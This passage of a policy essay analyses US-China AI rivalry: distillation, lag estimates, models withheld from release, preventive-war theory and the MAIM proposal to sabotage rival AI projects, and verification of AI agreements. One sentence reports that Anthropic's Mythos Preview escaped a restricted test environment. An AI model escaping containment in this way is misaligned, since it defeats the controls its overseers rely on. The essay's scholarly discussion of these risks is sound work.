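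According to The Decoder, test results for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, fit the accusation. The model came close to the best American ones at some kinds of programming but did much worse at hacking. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a distiller would collect few useful answers about it. But Moonshot may also have just worked harder on programming. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that none of the 35 test results Moonshot published concerned hacking. The blogger also found that leading Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones since about autumn 2025, but offers several explanations besides distillation. One is that catching up is easier when someone else has shown which methods are worth trying.

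If distillation explains much of China's progress, its gap with the United States might widen once American companies stop selling their best models or get better at blocking distillation. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (November 2026) raised the possibility of a nine-month lag and listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

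### Models that outsiders cannot test

A developer usually has its new models for weeks or months before customers do, and it may never release some of them. Rivals therefore compare released products while the developers are already using better models. This gap matters most when a model can help with AI research, because it may speed up work on the next model before outsiders know about the first.

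Claude Mythos Preview shows how long this period can be. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees could use the model, or an early version of it, from 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April but limited access to Project Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general sale on 9 June. An analyst who tested only products on general sale would have dated this level of capability to June, 15 weeks after Anthropic's employees had it.

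Even a spy who knew Anthropic's research plans might not have predicted what its Mythos Preview model could do. The company said that some of the model's hacking skills came from general improvements, not deliberate training. The model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, and escaped from a restricted test environment.

Friendly governments could check some of Anthropic's claims. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the advances of that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as among the largest the institute had seen since 2023. An Epoch AI review in June also found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear how much the ability to find them had improved in practice. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world.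 These other AI models could be next* (2026) quotes an April warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away.

Chinese observers had to rely mostly on what Anthropic published, and few loudly doubted it. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates several reactions from April. The technology magazine GeekPark defended the restriction as a way to alert defenders without arming attackers. Founder Park, a sister publication, was more cynical and imagined Anthropic selling protection to companies that shared its values. It also expected that once developers stopped selling their best models, laggards would struggle even to find out how those models worked. Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, saw both genuine concern about safety and an attempt to control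 prices.

China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC were more worried about national security. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Members of Project Glasswing could repair their systems first, while Chinese companies had to look for the flaws themselves. The analysts expected attacks on China, including those by foreign states, to become harder to detect, and thought the gap in security technology could widen.

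These fears came from a capability that Anthropic had announced and China could not use. None of the translated commentators claimed that Anthropic was hiding something stronger, which would have been the kind of worst-case inference American analysts made about Soviet missiles. But they were journalists, consultants and a security researcher, so their views are only indirect evidence of what Chinese officials thought.

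In June the American government imposed a much broader restriction. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed Fable 5 and its more restricted sibling, Mythos 5, under export controls covering every foreign country and foreign citizen. Anthropic responded by cutting off all customers, called the order a misunderstanding, and said it was working to restore access. By November it was selling a successor, Fable 5.2.

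The reasons for the order remain disputed. AInauten's *China may have accessed Mythos* summarises a report by the news site Semafor that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Nobody has confirmed this. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, instead emphasised a warning that users could get around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic says that China did not come up in its talks with the government. In April a company had restricted a model, citing safety, but two months later the state was treating the technology as a national security asset. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the first restriction was also meant to keep an advantage.

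### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap between U.S. and Chinese AI can differ widely even for the same model. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the gap had shrunk to perhaps 3 to 5 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought it was a matter of weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

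| Date | Source | Chinese lag | What the estimate compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 | Models on an index that combines many tests |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | 3 to 6 months | V4 with the best American models |
| May 2026 | CAISI | about 8 months | V4 with American models, on public and private tests |
| July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months | Hacking skills of models with public weights |
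| July 2026 | Interconnects | 3 to 5 months | Kimi K3 with American models, on early evidence |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Kimi K3 with older American models on Epoch's index |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | 8.6 to 11 months | Mythos Preview with the Chinese models expected to match it |

The choice of tests explains part of the spread. In the results DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing the results, and some had never been public, so DeepSeek could not have trained V4 on their answers. V4 solved 97 percent of the problems in one public mathematics contest, close to GPT-5.5's 100 percent. On a private test of translating software into another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored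 78 percent.

CAISI combines such results using a method from exam grading. The method gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability)). CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, and compares the two countries' trends in ability to calculate the lag in months.

The same formula shows why a lag of many months can look like a gap of a few percent. CAISI's scores imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's. If V4 solves half of the tasks on a test, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent. But if the test is so easy that V4 solves 95 percent, GPT-5.5 should lead by less than 5 points. Estimates of the gap in percent depend heavily on how hard the tests are.

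This makes several widely quoted figures hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost closed, and The Next Web gives the report's figure as 2.7 percent. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate for June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record. All of these figures are consistent with a lag of several months.

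The shorter of scaling01's two estimates is the age of the American models that Kimi K3 matches. The longer one is a forecast of the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and a Chinese model equal to it. The forecast is much less certain because it relies on past trends continuing and on a converted score for Mythos Preview. But a government that wants to know how long an American advantage will last needs a forecast of this kind.

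Nearly all of these estimates measure the time from one public release or announcement to another. They give the real gap between the laboratories only if American and Chinese developers wait equally long before releasing new models. Otherwise, the real gap is the measured gap plus the American delay minus the Chinese delay. If the measured gap is 5 months, and American companies wait 3.5 months before releasing a model while Chinese companies wait 1, the real gap is 7.5 months. If the Chinese companies waited 6 months, it would be 2.5. The blogger believes American companies hold their best models back for longer, partly because they test them more thoroughly for safety, but nobody outside the companies can measure either delay.

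Kimi K3 shows how quickly a surprising product can distort a comparison. The day after its release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). A week later, the British and American governments published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 tasks that required turning a known flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the most capable models did so in 20 tasks on average.

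In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. It was still dangerous, since it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The results were preliminary and covered only hacking, but they show that the American lead had not disappeared.

The hacking tests were also consistent with a claim made in May by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) sets this claim beside the release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later, as if the model had proved him wrong, but Kimi K3's success at building websites had little bearing on his claim.

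### The case that Americans underrate China

DeepSeek's rise in January 2025 surprised Americans even though the company had hidden little. It published its V3 model and a paper describing it in late December, then released R1, a reasoning model based on V3, on 20 January. According to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, American technology shares lost about $1 trillion soon afterwards, and hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek until then. Investors could have read the V3 paper a month earlier, so the surprise came more from inattention than from secrecy.

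The surprise also led some people to overcorrect. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote in March 2025 that R1 had replicated o1 only a month after OpenAI unveiled it. But OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1. Four months is still a short lag, equal to the smallest in Epoch's record.

In another article, the Foundation for American Innovation argues that Americans are "primed to be surprised once again" because they judge China by American goals, such as the best test scores and the largest data centres. China might instead win customers with cheap models that are good enough, as it has done in manufacturing. Gul adds that China has dozens of strong laboratories, so an outsider who follows only the best-known companies may miss the next DeepSeek. The reaction to Kimi K3 supports this, since American leaders had taken comfort in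 estimates of a 6 to 12 month lead. China's shortage of chips could mislead American analysts, as the supposed Soviet shortage of uranium ore once did.

### The case that China's sprint is overstated

A country can be close behind in AI capability without trying to build superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that China is sprinting towards superintelligence, and that Americans who act as if it were may create the race they fear.

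Other specialists describe China's priorities similarly. Chan points to the government's "AI Plus" initiative, which promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, education and public services. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing to make other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's policies. In a Brookings podcast, Chan and another specialist discuss China's lead in AI for physical machines and its push to make its own chips.

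This evidence is stronger on government policy than on companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company aims at AGI. If a chip shortage explains part of the government's restraint, the government's priorities could also change once Chinese factories make enough chips. That possibility is a reason to keep watching, but it does not show that a sprint has begun.

Some Americans benefit from the belief that China could overtake the United States in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) shows how companies and politicians use fear of China to argue against rules for AI. OpenAI warned the American government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued that without it the United States would lose to China. Anthropic, which warns that China could overtake the United States by 2028, instead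 wants tighter export controls, which would also hinder its competitors. These interests do not make the warnings false, but they are a reason to ask for evidence beyond the warnings.

Chinese state media make the same accusation in stronger terms. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) accuses the United States of "threat inflation". It cites a Wired report that a group with ties to AI investors offered influencers about $5,000 per TikTok video to spread messages about the Chinese threat. It also attacks CAISI's evaluations and calls an American intelligence assessment "hysterical" for stating that China aims to become the most influential AI power by 2030.

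The paid campaign is good evidence of an attempt to alarm the public, but the other two examples are weak. China's 2017 plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so the intelligence assessment was close to Beijing's declared policy. And CAISI does not always disparage Chinese models. In 2025 it judged DeepSeek's models worse than American ones on cost and performance, but in May 2026 it reported that V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Chinese state media also have reason to play down the threat, since Beijing wants the United States to lift export controls. Yet China Daily celebrates how small the gap has become. The two messages are compatible, because a strong competitor need not be dangerous, but neither is a neutral estimate.

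Threat inflation is easier to find in American claims about China's aims than in measurements of its AI models. The claim that Beijing is already racing to build superintelligence goes beyond the public evidence. Claims about capability have both overstated and understated what Chinese models can do, but testers have been able to correct them within days or weeks because Chinese developers release so many of their best models. American analysts had to wait years for a comparable check on their estimates of Soviet missiles.

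Chinese analysts have a harder task. They can see that American companies own far more chips, but they cannot inspect the leading models' weights, and they know from Mythos Preview that a company may have a major advance for months before selling it. They can therefore more easily imagine a dangerous American lead than Americans can imagine a Chinese one. A secret Chinese state project would be the main exception. It could hide its models from American testers, but training them on a very large cluster would still require buildings, power and chips that outsiders might notice.

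## Sabotage and preventive attack when a project cannot be observed

A government that fears a rival's hidden progress can try to speed up its own project, or it can attack the rival's before it succeeds. Political scientists call such an attack preventive because the attacker wants to stop the rival from becoming stronger, even if the rival has no plans to strike now.

### Attacking on suspicion

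In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) use game theory to explain why a state might attack a rival without proof that it is building a weapon. In their model, one state decides whether to invest in a weapon that takes time to build, and its rival decides whether to attack before the weapon is ready. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, it can credibly threaten to attack, so the first state does not invest and nobody fights. If the rival might miss the investment, the first state may be tempted to finish the weapon in secret. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion.

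A made-up example, simpler than their model, shows how much detection matters. A weapon is worth 10 to the state that builds it and costs 1 to build, and that state would lose 10 if attacked. For the rival, facing the finished weapon would be five times as bad as fighting a war to prevent it. The rival always attacks if it detects the work, and it never has false alarms.

| Chance of detecting the work | State builds the weapon | Rival attacks | Rival attacks a state that is building nothing |
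|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 90% | 72% |
| 20% | 24% | 84% | 63% |
| 40% | 29% | 56% | 35% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the rival has seen nothing, it has to be unpredictable about whether it attacks. The state would build if the rival never attacked without proof, but attacking every time would be pointless because the state would then gain nothing by building. In the first three rows, most attacks hit a state that is building nothing. A 45 percent chance of detection is enough to prevent this, because building is then no longer worth the risk.

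This peace depends on a believable threat of war. Debs and Monteiro find that war becomes more likely as information gets worse, and as the expected shift in power grows relative to the cost of fighting. The prospect of a very costly war can therefore deter even a badly informed state from attacking, which should make an open attack between the United States and China less likely than one on a weak country. *Peaceful Uncertainty* adds another reason for caution, arguing that existing models predict too many wars because they assume states know how power will shift, when states have to estimate it and keep revising their estimates.

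### How suspicion grows with time

A government that suspects a hidden project also has to decide how long it can wait. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model a nuclear programme that must pass through two stages. A hostile observer sometimes learns which stage the programme has reached. The observer tolerates the first stage but attacks if it learns the programme has reached the second.

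The longer an observer goes without news, the more suspicious it becomes. Suppose a programme has a 20 percent chance each year of completing the first stage, and the same chance of completing the second once it gets there. Everyone would know at once if it produced a bomb. By Bas and Coe's formula, after one year without news the observer should think the programme has a 17 percent chance of being in the second stage. After five years the chance is 50 percent, and after ten it is 67 percent. At some point the observer may attack without any new evidence, and it may find that the programme never got past the first stage.

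Some historical evidence suggests that governments are more likely to attack a rival's nuclear program when they think it is close to producing a bomb. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports that Bas and Coe examined a dataset of 219 cases. Preventive attacks were rare even when a bomb seemed close, occurring in about 6 percent of cases where intelligence put success less than four years away and 1.9 percent where success was further off. Governments were also more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider attacking when success seemed near. These percentages rest on very few attacks, and the United States was the only potential attacker whose intelligence estimates the researchers had.

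### Iraq before and after 1991

American intelligence underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 war and later overestimated it, partly because of the first mistake. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly turned to enriching uranium. One of its methods came from the Manhattan Project, and foreign experts weren't looking for it because they considered it obsolete. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the air war began in 1991, but United Nations inspectors later found more than 20.

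The political scientist Jack Levy writes that American leaders used popular fears of an Iraqi bomb as a main argument for war in 1991, and even more so in 2003. In 1991 those fears were more accurate than the intelligence. The bombers knew too few of the Iraqi programme's sites to end it, so inspectors did much of the dismantling after the war.

Iraq gave those inspectors good reason to distrust it. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads as they photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons and kept few records. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq admitted that it had loaded germs and toxins into bombs and missile warheads.

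By 2002 analysts could reasonably think that finding no weapons proved little, since their predecessors had also found little before 1991. Iraq could not easily correct them, because it had destroyed weapons without keeping the evidence. Analysts therefore used Iraq's past behaviour to interpret ambiguous clues. When Iraq tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes, most American agencies concluded it wanted them for enriching uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were better suited to rockets.

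Saddam deliberately added to the confusion about his weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for them after the invasion, found that he wanted Iran, Israel and people at home to remain unsure what he had (cited in Debs and Monteiro 2013, *What Caused the Iraq War?*). The political scientist David Lake, who debated Debs and Monteiro, adds that Saddam hoped to deter a revolt by Iraq's Shiite majority.

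### How much did uncertainty cause the 2003 war?

Debs and Monteiro think that uncertainty, together with American power, is enough to explain the invasion of Iraq. After the September 2001 attacks, American leaders had less confidence that their intelligence agencies would detect a threat in time. They also expected a war with Iraq to be much less harmful than facing a nuclear-armed Saddam. North Korea was closer to a bomb, but it could do terrible damage to America's allies with ordinary weapons, so a preventive war there would have been far more destructive.

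Lake objects that Bush administration officials were wrongly convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, and so were not uncertain. He also faults them for ignoring what it would cost to govern Iraq after the invasion. Debs and Monteiro reply that officials were unsure whether Iraq was arming, and feared that even if it wasn't, they would miss a future attempt. But they concede that the administration set an exceptionally high standard for evidence that Iraq had no weapons, which Kaufmann counts as a sign of threat inflation.

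The timing counts against uncertainty as the main cause of the Iraq war. Inspectors had returned in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Information was improving when the invasion began 13 days later. William Spaniel, another political scientist, also argues that imperfect information cannot explain the war, because Saddam took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before it.

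The intelligence also did not suggest that an Iraqi bomb was imminent. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies expected Iraq to have one between 2007 and 2009, or sooner if it got bomb fuel from abroad. Iraqi secrecy made the suspicion plausible to many people who had no wish to exaggerate, but it does not explain why the United States did not give the inspectors a few more months.

### What mutual sabotage requires each side to see

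Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply the logic of preventive attack to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to sabotage any rival's project that seems likely to win total dominance or escape human control, and they think this threat could deter such projects. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other. They say states could start with spying and covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

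Under MAIM, a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes that the state's project poses an unacceptable risk, even if the belief is false. Much therefore depends on whether rivals can see enough to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that serves customers. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the clearest sign of danger is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems develop the next generation without human researchers. Satellite photographs would not show that a data centre was being used this way.

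Each side also needs to know what would provoke the other. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rumours of a fortified data centre could be enough to frighten a rival. They also point out that sabotage is easy to disguise because training runs have unpredictable results. For the same reason, a developer whose training run fails through its own mistake may suspect sabotage. If it retaliates, the supposed attacker will see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

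Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, criticizes this part of the plan in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He fears that the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what turns out to be a national cloud-computing service. It might also miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until China had an overwhelming lead.

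Arnold thinks both errors are likely, partly because governments that concentrate on chips and data centres may miss better algorithms, like those behind DeepSeek's R1 model. Progress could also be too fast for spies to report in time, or spread across many laboratories. Spying itself could raise tensions, because a spy who learns how far a rival has got may also steal the means to catch up.

His most worrying scenario requires no breakthrough. If each side thinks the other suspects it of being close to one, each may expect an attack and decide to attack first. The owner of an attacked AI project could sabotage the attacker's project or respond by other means, though the project itself would not fire back as a missile force would. A developer that feared sabotage would also have a reason to understate its progress. A rival that discovered the deception would have no reason to believe later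 reassurances.

### Criticisms and the authors' reply

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI development, published another critique, *Refining MAIM*, in April 2025. It argues that a red line around fully automated AI research comes too late and is too hard to see. AI systems take over research gradually, so a developer could approach the line in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. A model's abilities can also improve after training, when the developer adds better tools.

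The critique also argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI suggests setting the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can observe more easily. This would reduce the guesswork, but it would also cover a great deal of harmless computing, so governments would find it much harder to accept.

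Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is more optimistic about visibility, arguing in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China could probably follow technical progress inside American projects because their security is weak. But many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might misread accurate reports. Predicting how a model will affect the balance of power is also much harder than knowing what it can do.

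Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that sabotage or threats of it would delay AI development by at least six months. He multiplies three rough guesses: a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then attack, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Nobody has a track record of forecasting events like these.

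Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to detect the recursion. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact red line. They add that states can explain their limits through talks or, if those fail, through small acts of sabotage that warn of worse to come.

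Hendrycks and Khoja are right that two frightened governments might attack each other's laboratories even if nobody had written about MAIM. But a doctrine that treats sabotage as normal self-defence makes it politically easier to act on a false alarm. Secrecy also conflicts with using sabotage as a warning. A victim who mistakes sabotage for an ordinary fault learns nothing from it, but if the sabotage is recognisable, the attacker has to accept responsibility. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on victims knowing who attacked them. That may be true when the aim is to stop a project, but it is much less true when the aim is to send a message.

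One of the historical examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests that rivals may tolerate more than the theory predicts. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but it did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

### A fairly accurate warning can still usually be wrong

Suppose, purely for illustration, that analysts assess rival AI projects 1,000 times, and that 10 of these assessments concern a project that has made a dangerous breakthrough. The analysts rely on a warning sign, such as a sudden increase in computing at a research site. The sign appears in 90 percent of the cases with a breakthrough and 5 percent of those without one.

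| | Breakthrough | No breakthrough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| No warning sign | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |

About 50 of the 59 alarms are false, so an alarm means only a 15 percent chance of a breakthrough. The sign is still informative, because the chance was 1 percent before the alarm. But an official who hears that the sign appears in nine out of ten breakthroughs may wrongly conclude that nine out of ten alarms are real.

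Whether a government would attack at a 15 percent chance depends on how much worse than a war it thinks a breakthrough would be. In the earlier example, where the finished weapon was five times as bad as a war, the rival would attack only if it put the chance above 20 percent. A government that thought a breakthrough ten times as bad as a war would attack at any chance above 10 percent. It would therefore attack after every alarm, and about 85 percent of its attacks would be mistakes.

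A second sign of the same accuracy would raise the chance to about 77 percent, but only if the two signs are wrong for different reasons. A new cloud service could lead a company to buy chips, hire engineers and expand its power supply at once. An analyst who counted these as three separate warnings would be far too confident.

### Whether openness protects a project or helps an attacker

Openness can prevent some of these mistakes. If better information about ordinary computing cut false alarms from 5 percent of harmless cases to 1 percent, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 15 to about 48 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly expect transparency to spare data centres that only serve customers.

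The two nuclear models give different results when the project really is dangerous. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state does not start arming if it knows its rival would see it. In Bas and Coe's model, the observer tolerates early work, so the programme always goes ahead. Better monitoring generally reduces mistaken attacks in their model, but once monitoring is reasonably good, further improvement usually raises the total chance of war because the observer catches more programmes near completion.

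AI development looks more like the second case. Companies have commercial reasons to keep improving their models, and rivals have tolerated this so far. A rival that could follow their progress closely would be less likely to attack a harmless project, but it would also know when a dangerous one was about to succeed.

Nuclear inspections have not reliably protected the countries that accepted them from attack. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers a good number of strikes on officially peaceful programmes under IAEA safeguards, including Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor. Inspectors were still working in Iran when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Attackers may have chosen these programmes because they distrusted the owners, so the cases do not show that inspections cause attacks.

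Attacks can also destroy the visibility that made them possible. Modern Diplomacy's *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2026) notes that the 2025 strikes left the location of Iran's nuclear material uncertain, and that the campaign of March 2026 increased the uncertainty. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. If the comparison holds, a government that sabotages a rival's AI project should expect to know less about the project that replaces it, because the rival would have strong reason to hide that one better.

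An AI project's schedule could be as useful to a saboteur as a list of its vulnerabilities. Announcing the exact date when automated research will start could give a rival a deadline for attacking.

Complete secrecy can endanger a developer that is far ahead. Delaney points out that a rival which can still steal the leader's models has less reason to attack, because it can expect to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the best models. Better security would therefore protect the leader's technology, but the options left to its weakest rivals would be more violent. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of security for this reason, though that would also make the models easier for criminals to steal.

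## Verifying an AI project without giving its secrets away

A rival is less likely to attack or race against a harmless AI project if it can check what the project is doing. But inspectors may also learn how to copy the project or where to bomb it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to agreements that limit weapons.

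### Two requirements for a deal

Arms races waste money that both sides could save by agreeing to stop. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they seldom agree, because a state can let inspectors in to prove that it is keeping its word. According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections must reveal enough that cheating is not worthwhile, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

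In a made-up example, a state gains 10 from cheating if nobody notices and loses 15 if inspectors catch it. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 40 percent. The inspecting state values the deal at 12 and will break it if inspections give it secrets worth more. Each extra 10 percentage points of detection exposes secrets worth 2 if the inspected state keeps little else near the weapons, and 6 if it keeps much else there.

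| Weapons | Chance of detection without inspections | Inspections must add | Inspections can safely add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to see from outside | 50% | Nothing | Not needed | Deal without inspections |
| Hidden, with few other secrets nearby | 10% | 30 points | 60 points | Deal with inspections |
| Hidden, with many other secrets nearby | 10% | 30 points | 20 points | No deal |

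If successful cheating were worth 30, detection would have to reach 67 percent, and the deal in the second row would only just remain possible. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspections expose nothing except cheating. Inspectors could then watch so closely that a cheater would gain no more than it would by arming openly without a deal. Fast progress in AI would therefore not by itself rule out an agreement.

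### What happened in earlier negotiations

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. The naval treaties did not need inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies or newspapers would notice it. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material were. British ministers worried that France would then stop believing in the British guarantee it relied on against German attack. An AI developer that is weaker than its allies or investors think has a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

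During the Cold War, the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their long-range missiles in 1972, after satellites made cheating easier to detect. Intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to watch because they could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned these missiles, used narrower inspections. The Americans devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a detector that measured neutrons to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside.

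Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq is more debatable. Following the researcher Gregory Koblentz, they argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors because he feared a coup, not because he wanted to keep Iran unsure about his weapons. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. He obstructed inspectors mostly at sensitive sites, such as his palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. But that service had also hidden his weapons programmes, so obstruction there does not prove which secret he was protecting. Coe and Vaynman's claim that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off is too confident, because the United States invaded less than two weeks after inspectors had reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

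### Where AI fits

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies a scheme from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023), which classifies technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widely used, they will learn many unrelated secrets in the process.

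| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: treaties, at first without inspections | Warships: treaties that governments checked mainly through intelligence |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel production: close inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and later spacecraft: almost no limits |

A technology can be harder to control when it has both peaceful and military uses. In the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on antisatellite weapons to cover the American space shuttle, since a craft that can repair a satellite can also damage one. The Americans struggled to find a way to prove they would not use the shuttle as a weapon, and the talks failed.

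General-purpose AI has both problems. The same model can help a company write software or help an army plan an attack, and both companies and armies use such models for many other tasks. Katzke and Futerman accept that these problems make arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed.

Inspectors can count an AI project's chips and measure its electricity use without learning how its models work. But a rival worries most about what the unreleased models can do and how quickly they are improving, and evidence of this lies in the weights, algorithms and internal test results that the developer most wants to protect. In the INF talks, the Americans needed to know a missile's type, and a sensor could reveal that without revealing the missile's design. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that AI has no comparable physical measurement that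 would expose a harmful system in advance.

### Could shared danger make weak inspections good enough?

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about a treaty that covers only superintelligence. They assume, as the case for racing does, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. If so, they argue, a race could provoke a war, produce a system that nobody controls, or give a few people enough power to end democracy at home, so each state would prefer that nobody raced and would race only if it expected its rival to.

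In the paper's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The paper's table, read in the usual way, reverses these last two payoffs, but the text makes the intended meaning clear.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival is doing the same. Even inspections that left a lot of doubt could give it that much confidence.

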